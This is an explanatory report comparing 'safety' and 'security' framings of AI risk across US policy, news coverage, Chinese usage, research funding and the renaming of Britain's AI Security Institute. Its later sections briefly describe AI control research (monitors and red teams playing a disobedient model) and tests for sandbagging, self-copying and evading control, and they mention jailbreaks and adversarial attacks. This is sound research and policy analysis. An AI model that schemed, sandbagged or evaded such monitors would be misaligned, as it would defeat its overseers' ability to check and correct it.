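### A White House order and a security commission

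The clearest contrast in the study is between two official documents. One is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The other is a 2019 interim report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. The figures show each code's share of all the codings in the document:

| Code | Executive order (2023) | Commission report (2019) |
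|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Risk" accounted for another 42.24 percent of the codings in the order. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times, and "adversary" made up 5.5 percent of its codings. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security emphasized security even more, with "militarization" at 43.7 percent.

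Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate shapes its language, with civilian departments fitting a new danger into the rules they already administer and defence bodies looking for an opponent. They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-language documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-language ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence for it inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership had a section on protecting America's advantage, while his 2020 order on federal use of AI used milder language and treated national security mostly as a side issue. Because both orders came from the same president, the difference slightly favours the institutional explanation.

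A simpler explanation is that the writers had different assignments. A national security commission will write about armies, and an order directing agencies will cover regulation, whatever the writers think of the danger. It would be better to compare two documents with the same task from different institutions, or from the same institution under different presidents. The texts the researchers discuss all date from 2024 or earlier, so they also leave out the second Trump administration and its 2026 executive order.

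### Humanity and the nation

Scientists in the study mostly described a danger to everyone. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024 in which they referred to "humanity" and to states in the plural. They also called risks "catastrophic", which was more urgent than the language the researchers found in the government documents. But the participants proposed research and international regulation as remedies, so the researchers class the statements as risk language.

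They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as threat language. Its signatories said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A critic who called such fears fictional in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still asked for regulation of AI's "real risks" and wrote about the public in general rather than any particular country.

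There were exceptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in a long 2024 essay that the United States must protect the "free world" from rivals such as China. *Project 2025*, a policy programme by conservative American think tanks, demanded an end to helping the Chinese Communist Party use AI. The audience may explain much of this pattern. Scientists who write a statement at an international meeting need wording that people from several countries will sign, which rules out "our nation".

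### The argument for risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend describing AI as a risk rather than a threat. Officials who convince the public of a threat can bypass normal decision-making, divert money from other needs and prolong a sense of crisis to justify surveillance. If the threat is a rival state, that state will probably respond in kind, making an agreement harder to reach. The researchers cite Nathan Sears, who found that attempts to treat a danger as common to all humanity usually failed when great powers put their own security first. Risk language has no enemy in it, so other governments can adopt it, and over time AI can become a matter of ordinary policy. Makers of drugs and aircraft already have reporting duties similar to those in Biden's order, which covered training runs and test results.

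The researchers concede that constant risk language about diffuse dangers may lead people to accept insecurity and surveillance as permanent. Their examples also show that national-security arguments can do some good. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated a ban only after they had begun dismantling their programmes for their own reasons. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal. The researchers conclude that the effect depends less on whom a speaker wants to protect than on how the speaker describes the threat and which measures follow.

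The recommendation therefore rests mainly on theory. They didn't measure whether any reader changed their mind or any law turned out differently. Their best example of risk language, Biden's order, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. The wording may have had nothing to do with the revocation, but the case doesn't support the claim that risk language makes policy last.

The sample is also small, at 25 texts, which the researchers chose by hand for a study of one country. It includes no conservative news outlet. The researchers do not report that a second person coded the same passages as a check. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has an interest in seeing governments manage such risks. The study is a good guide to the kinds of language in use but not to how common each kind is.

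### The arms race in the news

CSET's 2020 study *Mainframes* looked for descriptions of AI as a competition in more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and the military news site Defense One. It counted commercial phrases such as "battle for talent" as well as military ones such as "arms race", so its category is wider than the national-security framing.

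The number of articles describing a competition kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because other AI coverage grew faster. The famous headlines about a new global arms race came later, in *Wired* in 2017 and *The Wall Street Journal* in 2018. Looking only at such headlines would wrongly suggest that these stories made up a growing share of AI coverage.

CSET's researchers also recorded why people used the frame. Most were explaining the state of the world, but a growing share wanted to change policy or criticise the frame itself. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they were most often French and Russian government officials. In a follow-up study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames and found competition more often than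 killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work.

### Misuse, failure and extinction since 2022

Three newer studies use AI models to sort news articles. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the harms into seven categories, and one article could fall into several.

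Of the American articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm. Misuse by malicious actors, the category closest to security framing, appeared in 31.1 percent, and failures of the AI system itself, the category closest to safety framing, appeared in 20.0 percent. American outlets covered misuse less than outlets in any other country in the sample. Australian and British outlets covered it most, in about 38 percent of articles each.

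American outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing covered misuse in 43.1 percent of their articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-wing outlets. The right-wing figure comes from only about 460 articles. The gap may not be further evidence that conservatives prefer to hear about security, because the hostile actor on both sides was usually a domestic political opponent instead of a foreign state or a hacker. The examples that Allaham and colleagues quote from right-wing outlets include the government misusing AI to "make AI woke" and to remove conservative thought from the internet, while left-wing outlets worried that AI would help spread far-right conspiracy theories. Sakina Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, calls Fox News's version of this "red-techno scares".

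Among the quoted examples of system failure, those from right-wing outlets concerned human extinction and loss of control, while those from left-wing outlets concerned chatbots with weak guardrails. The conservative press therefore uses catastrophe language too. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, found existential risk in 7.24 percent of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The share was 9.1 percent in right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent in left-wing ones.

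That difference is too small to trust much, because the sorting was less reliable in this study. An *F1 score* measures both how many of the right cases a model finds and how many of its finds are right. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o scored 0.90 in the six-country study but only 0.60 in this one, when it had more categories to choose from. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had identified. In both studies, the researchers read only English articles and lost most of the articles they had located, many of them behind paywalls.

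Negative coverage of AI may also reflect how negative the press is in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two AI models state the moral of each news story about AI from outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in the North American stories than elsewhere. But North American journalists are more negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimate a 33.1 percent chance that a North American article about AI is negative, compared with 40.8 percent for articles that only mention AI in passing. After they allowed for the general tone of the stories, the gap in caution shrank to 5.0 points.

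The researchers report shares for the whole period from 2022 to autumn 2024, so readers can't tell whether the framing changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or the extinction statement of May 2023. The data also end before the big changes of 2025 and 2026. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examines EU policy documents and media articles in relation to two events, the spread of ChatGPT and the arrival of the EU AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, along with computing resources, education and large-scale risks. Cybersecurity was thus a prominent theme while European legislators were writing a law about safety.

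### What is known about officials themselves

There is little evidence, most of it indirect, on how legislators and civil servants react to either framing. CSET's finding about the Senate and the Defense Department shows who used competition language to press for change, but not whether it persuaded their colleagues. The 2026 study that had AI models sort policy documents shows how fine the distinctions can be. Under *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a document about cybersecurity is classed as national security if it stresses hostile states and critical infrastructure, and as safety and security if it stresses testing, audits and incident reports. The people who write such documents may never have considered this distinction.

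Advisers also give officials methods for analyzing risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) offers one that is common in national security analysis, which breaks a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. An official who uses it will look for a threat first, which is easy to find when somebody has planted a false invoice but harder when the problem is how a company trained its agent. The briefing book partly corrects for this by telling readers to examine the people and procedures around a model as well as the model itself.

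*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push to adopt AI for national security changes how institutions judge risk. The American military has its own safety standard, which defines how much risk is acceptable, and such standards can set precedents for civilian systems. If officials relax them in the name of keeping up with a rival, the public may end up with less safe technology. Security framing could plausibly affect law in this way, but the article does not measure the effect.

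A direct test would give randomly chosen officials the same briefing in different words. But even if all 535 members of Congress took part, split into two groups, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Legislative staff would make better subjects because they are more numerous and write much of the law. Interviews are easier to arrange, but an official asked why a bill uses the word "security" may give the reason that sounds best rather than the real one.

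### One Chinese word, two English ones

Chinese officials don't have to choose between the two labels, because *anquan* means both safety and security. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI was like a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. CCTV (2026), the state broadcaster, explained that running fast meant development and running steadily meant *anquan*, with laws and ethical rules as the reins. An English translator would probably write "safety" there. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the same word in an essay about hostile forces, and the English translation uses "security".

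Translators have to decide each time:

| Chinese text | Chinese wording | English wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge by AI companies, December 2024 | AI *anquan* commitments | "AI safety and security" |
| National research network, February 2025 | China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network | "China AI Safety and Development Association" |
| Standards body's framework, September 2025 | AI *anquan* governance framework | "AI Safety Governance Framework" |
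| National emergency plan, 2025 | AI *anquan* incidents | "AI security incidents" |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | AI *anquan* barrier | "AI Security Barrier" |

The research network presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The word "safety" suits that purpose, and it comes first in the network's English name, whereas the Chinese name puts development first. In a separate report, the Carnegie Endowment describes the standards body's framework as a full statement of how Chinese experts understand AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an online essay, uses both English words within a few sentences. It says that the emergency plan lists "AI security incidents" alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that the "AI Safety Governance Framework" covers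 AI help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves out of control. A reader who didn't know Chinese might think the two words referred to separate policies.

In these examples the English word depends on the subject and the expected reader. Translators used "safety" in a text for foreign AI researchers and "security" in a text by a spy chief. They chose the word after the Chinese authors had settled the policy, so it can't have caused the policy.

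Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a 2024 pledge to test AI models. The Carnegie researcher Scott Singer took it as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Sheehan (2024) had already argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that such concerns were becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though they were still tied to geopolitical competition.

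The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against this reading. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards that list 31 "main *anquan* risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, a practice that the standards call red teaming. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standards. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two only praised the government, and the third also praised it but recommended some programmes.

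There is evidence for both readings. The chatbot test shows that political rules shape Chinese models' answers, but it doesn't show that the companies ignore other dangers. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is said to test its models for extreme risks without publishing the results. Lee thinks developers worry more about breaking content rules, because that can put them out of business. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in the pledge will probably think of tests for dangerous abilities, while a Chinese company may think first of the question bank.

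The Chinese case suggests that the label matters less than who has authority over the subject. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, but officials still have distinct priorities and can name them by adding another word, as in *zhengzhi anquan*, political security. According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator want control over information, while the economic planners want AI in use everywhere quickly, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and similar products by 2027. Scientists and officials concerned with frontier risks form a smaller group with much less power. But China differs from the United States in its politics, courts and press as well as its vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word.

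### The Chinese debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026 three researchers at Anthropic said that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together. Chinese media reported the warning within days. The nationalist newspaper *Global Times* ran a report with the headline "Doomsday Warning" (translated in Cowhig, 2026). China's foreign ministry then dismissed slowing down as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Chinese state media and the American president both rejected a safety argument by describing it as a move in the rivalry between their countries.

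Chen Yixin's essay appeared on September 13, during this argument. According to Lee, Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use fake audio and video to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, but did not ask anyone to slow AI development. This is threat language in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, although the measures mostly extend what the state already does.

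Foreign journalists described the difference in similar ways. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, said Beijing was more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue machines. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* report, the imagined official response to a rogue AI is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible.

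Scientists in China nevertheless warn of catastrophe much as American scientists do. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI *anquan* and governance, told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, according to the news site Guancha (2026). In January, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), had published a conversation with him about superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* covers more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. Most of the Chinese summaries were serious and urgent, but they often left out rivalry with the United States and the Party's control of AI, so readers got the safety argument with less of the politics.

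In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Others read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

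Four days after the article appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The article may not have led to the agreement, because the two governments had already agreed in September, when Chinese officials were still calling American warnings fearmongering, to hold regular talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

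## Research money under each label

A government agency that funds research has to use the terms "safety" and "security" more precisely than a minister making a speech. Its *call for proposals*, which invites researchers to apply, sets out which projects are eligible. Two American agencies distinguished safety from security in their calls, and Qi and colleagues cite both calls as evidence that funders treat the two as separate subjects.

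### Two American programmes

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at American universities, offered $20 million over two years for work on the safety of systems that learn from data. Under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), it expected to make about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each. Applicants had to define precisely what "safe" meant for their system and give rigorous evidence that the system met the definition. The foundation wanted to prevent crashes and prediction errors, but also systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a general form of the wrong-goal explanation of the hospital agent. It excluded security work, stating that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

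Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked charitable foundations, were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The first round divided $10.9 million among 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracts. One project used distributional reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the whole range of results an action might have, including rare bad ones, instead of only the average.

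In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, issued a call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, for defences against people who manipulate what a machine-learning system sees or learns from. A DARPA official gave the example of a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

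DARPA scored each defence by how much of the damage it undid. Let N be the system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The score is

(M − P) / (N − P)

Suppose a system recognises 90 percent of objects, an attack cuts this to 10 percent, and a defence brings it back to 66 percent. The score is (66 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.7. A perfect defence would score 1. For images, DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 in the first year, above 0.7 in the next phase and above 0.95 by the end of the four-year programme.

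DARPA set no total budget for GARD in advance. Its March 2019 budget plans allotted the program $6.1 million for that fiscal year and requested $17.2 million for 2020. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending. One of the larger known awards, $3.2 million, went to Tom Goldstein's team for a project on attacks that alter a system's inputs or corrupt its training data, according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. Another team, from Georgia Tech and Intel, worked on software that locates objects in pictures, though Georgia Tech said there were no known real-world attacks on such software. Critics often fault safety research for preparing for dangers nobody has seen, and DARPA was doing the same under a security label.

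### Research that fitted neither call

DARPA excluded work on general resistance to random disturbances because an attacker can reliably cause failures that such disturbances almost never would. The National Science Foundation wanted systems that withstand rare natural events and did not address attackers.

A researcher might want a car to recognise a stop sign when part of it is hidden. Mud hides a random part of the sign, while a vandal with a sticker picks the part that confuses the car most. The foundation could have funded research on the mud problem and DARPA research on the sticker problem. A proposal that gave equal weight to both would have had to drop one of them to fit either call for proposals.

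DARPA's call excluded work on the theft of private data from a model and on the ordinary cybersecurity of AI systems, as did the foundation's sentence about adversaries. *Jailbreaks*, prompts that make a chatbot ignore its rules, are harder to classify. Qi and colleagues describe critics who think jailbreaks matter little because chatbots' bomb-making advice is naive and impractical. A security researcher could answer that somebody broke a rule that was supposed to hold. The foundation's call excluded jailbreaks because the person writing the prompt is an adversary, even though any harm would fall on the public.

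The gap between the two programmes may not have prevented much research. DARPA's call closed in April 2019, almost four years before the foundation's opened, so nobody had to choose between them. Funders also exclude subjects because another programme covers them, which is the reason DARPA gave for leaving out ordinary cybersecurity. The two calls show that officials separated the subjects on paper, but showing that this did harm would require finding good proposals that no agency would fund.

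DARPA also funded research under the safety label. The same budget plans, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), include a programme called Assured Autonomy, which aimed to guarantee the safety of self-directed machines that learn. Its description closely resembles the foundation's later call, and both use the phrase "learning-enabled". The programme received $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020.

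### The schemes of 2025 and 2026

More recent funders tend to use both words. Britain's AI Safety Institute announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the scheme kept its name after the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The grants support 20 projects on how AI affects systems such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the total at about £4 million, but that is 20 times the maximum grant of £200,000, so the true figure may be lower.

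The institute opened its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, on March 5, 2025, a few weeks after the renaming, with grants from £50,000 to £200,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says the fund addresses "four critical AI security challenges" and names cyber-attacks and misuse as examples, but also invites proposals on safe AI development more widely.

The largest British scheme funds research on alignment, the central problem in the safety framing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its start, a week after the White House called for similar funding. By the end of the first round, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition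 to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The institute at first expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

In the United States, DARPA followed GARD with a narrower, more military programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, in which a red team attacks AI-controlled ground vehicles and helicopters that could soon be in use. DARPA has also funded work that combines safety and security, including a project that aims to make language models behave consistently, adapt to new situations and resist attack (University of Maryland, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*). The National Science Foundation put "safety, security, and privacy" into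 the title of a programme for open-source software, the freely shared code on which many other programs depend. It gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each (*NSF invests in safeguarding open-source ecosystems*).

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' trade body, uses the safety label for both safety and security research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their operators, and another is building a detector for dangerous biological proteins. Several of the fund's requests for proposals were specifically about cybersecurity and biosecurity.

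The table shows funding for the main schemes in US dollars, converted at the rate Transformer used for the British launch (£15 million = $20 million). Each figure covers one budget year or one round of grants.

| Scheme | Label | $ million | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Security | 6.1 (2019), 17.2 (2020), 10.0 (2024) | 2020 and 2024 are requests |
| Assured Autonomy | Safety | 15.7 (2018), 17.5 (2019), 25.6 (2020) | 2020 is a request |
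| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safety | 10 | Partly charitable money |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Safety | About 5 | May be a maximum |
| Alignment Project | Safety subject, security institute | About 36 | Many funders, several countries |
| AI Safety Fund | Safety, including cyber and biological threats | Over 5 | Industry fund |
| Open-source programme | Both | Up to 12 | Software in general, not AI |

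The DARPA figures cover one year of work, while a grant round funds several years, so the table overstates the size of the grant schemes relative to DARPA's spending.

Some kinds of support do not belong in the table. The Alignment Project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT, and introductions to private investors. Credits are worth their face value only to a team that needs that much computing. Venture capital buys a share of a company, and a security firm that raises it may spend most of it on sales staff. Bug bounties have a similar problem, because a company can advertise a large reward and pay nothing all year, and people who search without finding anything earn nothing.

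### Whether the security label pays better

The two American calls give some support to the idea that security attracts more money. DARPA requested $17.2 million for GARD in 2020, while the National Science Foundation offered $10 million a year for safety. DARPA's overall cybersecurity budget also gives some support, with a request of $259 million for 2020, about ten times the figure for Assured Autonomy.

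The comparison between GARD and Assured Autonomy is fairer, because the same agency requested money for both in the same document. Its 2020 request for Assured Autonomy, the safety programme, was about 50% larger than its request for GARD. The gap may reflect age, since GARD was newer and programmes usually start small. But GARD's 2020 request was almost the same as Assured Autonomy's 2019 budget, which suggests that the "security" label did not bring GARD extra money.

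Both DARPA programmes served the armed forces, which wanted to use machines that learn but could not do so if the machines crashed or an enemy could blind them. DARPA justified Assured Autonomy as a way to get such machines into service faster, and GARD as essential if the military was to rely on them where an enemy might interfere. When GARD ended, DARPA gave some of its tools to the Pentagon office that spreads AI through the armed forces, though it also published tools for anyone to use. The $259 million for cybersecurity also met a military need, because the Defense Department owns vast networks that people attack every day.

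The National Science Foundation had no buyer waiting for its results, and its two programmes received similar amounts under different labels. The safety programme awarded $10.9 million in its first round, and the open-source programme, which has "security" in its title, awarded at most $12 million. These four programmes are too few, and too different in subject, to show what determines a budget, but they fit the view that a customer who needs protection raises it more than the label does. Such a customer is easier to find for security research, because a bank or an army knows what it would lose in an attack. The people whom a misaligned system might harm are spread across the whole public, with no shared body to buy protection for them.

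The larger American budgets sometimes avoided both "safety" and "security". For 2025, the White House requested $310 million for a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy technology", more than any scheme in the table. The UK government argued for the Alignment Project by saying that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. Comparing only the safety and security labels therefore leaves out officials who found it easier to win support by appealing to trust and economic growth.

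### New money and relabelled money

A label has attracted new money only if the funder would otherwise have spent it on something else. Open Philanthropy's $5 million does not meet this condition, because the foundation already had a budget for AI risk. The National Science Foundation's share is more likely to meet it, but that money may have come from its other computing programmes.

The institute's grants grew from about £4 million to over £27 million with the Alignment Project, after it changed its name, but this is weak evidence that the security label attracts more research money. Much of the increase came from outside the British government. Canada's AI Safety Institute and its Australian counterpart, which both kept "safety" in their names, supported the project. The institute had also planned its earlier grants under the old name, and a second scheme is often larger than the first.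 Supporters of the renaming could reply that ministers might have refused to fund alignment at an institute with the old name, but the grant figures can't confirm this.

The UK AI Security Institute has changed how it describes its alignment research, but the research is much the same. *Our priority research areas* includes the questions of how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" and how to design systems that would not attempt such actions. Both have been standard questions in alignment research for years, and a researcher could answer them without considering foreign spies or hackers.

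DARPA's 2019 budget plans contain a smaller trace of renaming. One sentence in the entry for GARD refers to the programme as "RAIAD", apparently an earlier name, but gives the same aim as the rest of the entry.

Researchers have an obvious reason to do the same with their proposals, but there seems to be no published survey of how often AI researchers do it. The wording of their applications, such as how often they use "safety", is poor evidence because the funder dictates some of it. The National Science Foundation told applicants to begin every title with "SLES", the initials of its safety programme, and returned proposals unread if they had no section headed "Safety Plan".

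A better method would be to follow the same teams from one grant to the next and compare their work. If a team studied muddy stop signs for the foundation and then stop signs with stickers on them for DARPA, its papers should show whether it had begun to model an attacker who picks the worst spot on the sign or had only changed its wording.

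## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The institute is a research body inside the government's technology department, not a regulator. It tests the most capable AI models, often before release, and studies ways to make them safer. Because it publishes its aims, teams and budget, it is easier to track through a change of name than a grant would be.

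### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, where defence and foreign ministers meet every year. In its press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The examples it gave were all of people using AI to do harm, by developing chemical and biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks, or committing crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

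Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess frontier models, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day the government signed an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

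Earlier that week, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* interpreted the new name as a move towards American policy and technology companies, which had disliked the previous government's caution. The timing fits this interpretation, but officials had probably prepared a new team and several partnerships before Vance spoke, and Kyle gave a different reason.

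Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He had already said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, had said it had focused on security from the start.

In the statement, Kyle also cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated this warning and added that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Members of Parliament thus received a wider account of the risks than the Munich press release, which most journalists used and which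 described only misuse.

### Whether the priorities had always been the same

Kyle's claim can be checked against the institute's founding paper. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control as likely areas for early tests. The table compares these areas with the Munich announcement and with the research areas on the institute's website in mid-2026.

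| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Munich, February 2025 | Website, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Named | Named | Cyber misuse, safeguards |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Not named | Named, with a new team | Not listed separately |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded | Not listed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named | Not mentioned | Human influence |
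| Loss of control | Named | Not mentioned | Control, autonomy |
| Alignment | No separate heading | Not mentioned | Alignment |

Kyle's "always" does not fit what the founding paper said about bias. Officials planned to test for "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. But they said only what the tests would "likely" cover, and they wanted the institute to avoid duplicating others' work. Hogarth may be right that the scientists concentrated on security in practice.

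Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, such as through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion and said the government had previously promised to tackle such harms through the institute. The institute's founding paper supports this account. A competition that pays for technical solutions to bias also doesn't replace a government team that tests the leading models before their public release.

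Kyle's statement is accurate on weapons, hacking and ties to the security services. The institute's founding paper already committed it to testing whether AI could help criminals and weapon-makers, and to drawing on defence and intelligence specialists. In November 2024 the institute became a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, alongside GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the defence laboratory that Kyle named in Munich three months later (Civil Service World, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) traces the merging of AI and cybersecurity in British policy to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the process was well under way before the institute was renamed.

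The founding paper also defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them, disrupt them or steal information. Under these definitions, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack is a safety problem, because nobody has attacked the chatbot. Most of the security risks Kyle listed would therefore have counted as safety risks in 2023. He used "security" to mean national security, whereas the department had used it to mean cybersecurity.

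Official accounts of what changed also differ. Kyle said the work would stay the same. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. An OECD analyst wrote in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) that the new name came with a broader mandate, including AI-enabled cyber threats. The OECD's account is the least accurate, because the founding paper already covered cyber threats. Compared with that paper, the remit became narrower on bias and a little wider on crime.

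### Research after the renaming

The institute's published work covers dangers without a human attacker, which many people who worried about the new name expected it to neglect. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised for researchers. One team would work on safeguards against misuse, and two others, Control and Alignment, would work on loss of control.

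Researchers in *AI control* assume that a model may be trying to defeat its operators, and look for precautions that would work anyway. For example, a second AI system might watch all of an agent's actions and send suspicious ones to a person to check. A red team tests the precaution by playing the disobedient model and trying to get past it. The institute expected such methods to fail once models became so capable that human checkers could not follow their work. It therefore also wanted research on alignment, so that models would not try to defeat their operators.

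The institute described this research as the next stage of its work. It had spent the previous year building tests of dangerous abilities and would now expand its research on reducing the danger. Because the expansion followed a year of preparation, the name change a month earlier probably had little to do with it.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas, three of which (alignment, control and autonomy) concern loss of control. Autonomy covers whether a model can conduct AI research by itself, copy itself without permission, or evade attempts to control it. Beaumont reports that in 2025 the institute built a set of tests for early signs of self-copying. It also tried ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on a test. Its software for control experiments, ControlArena, is free for other researchers to use.

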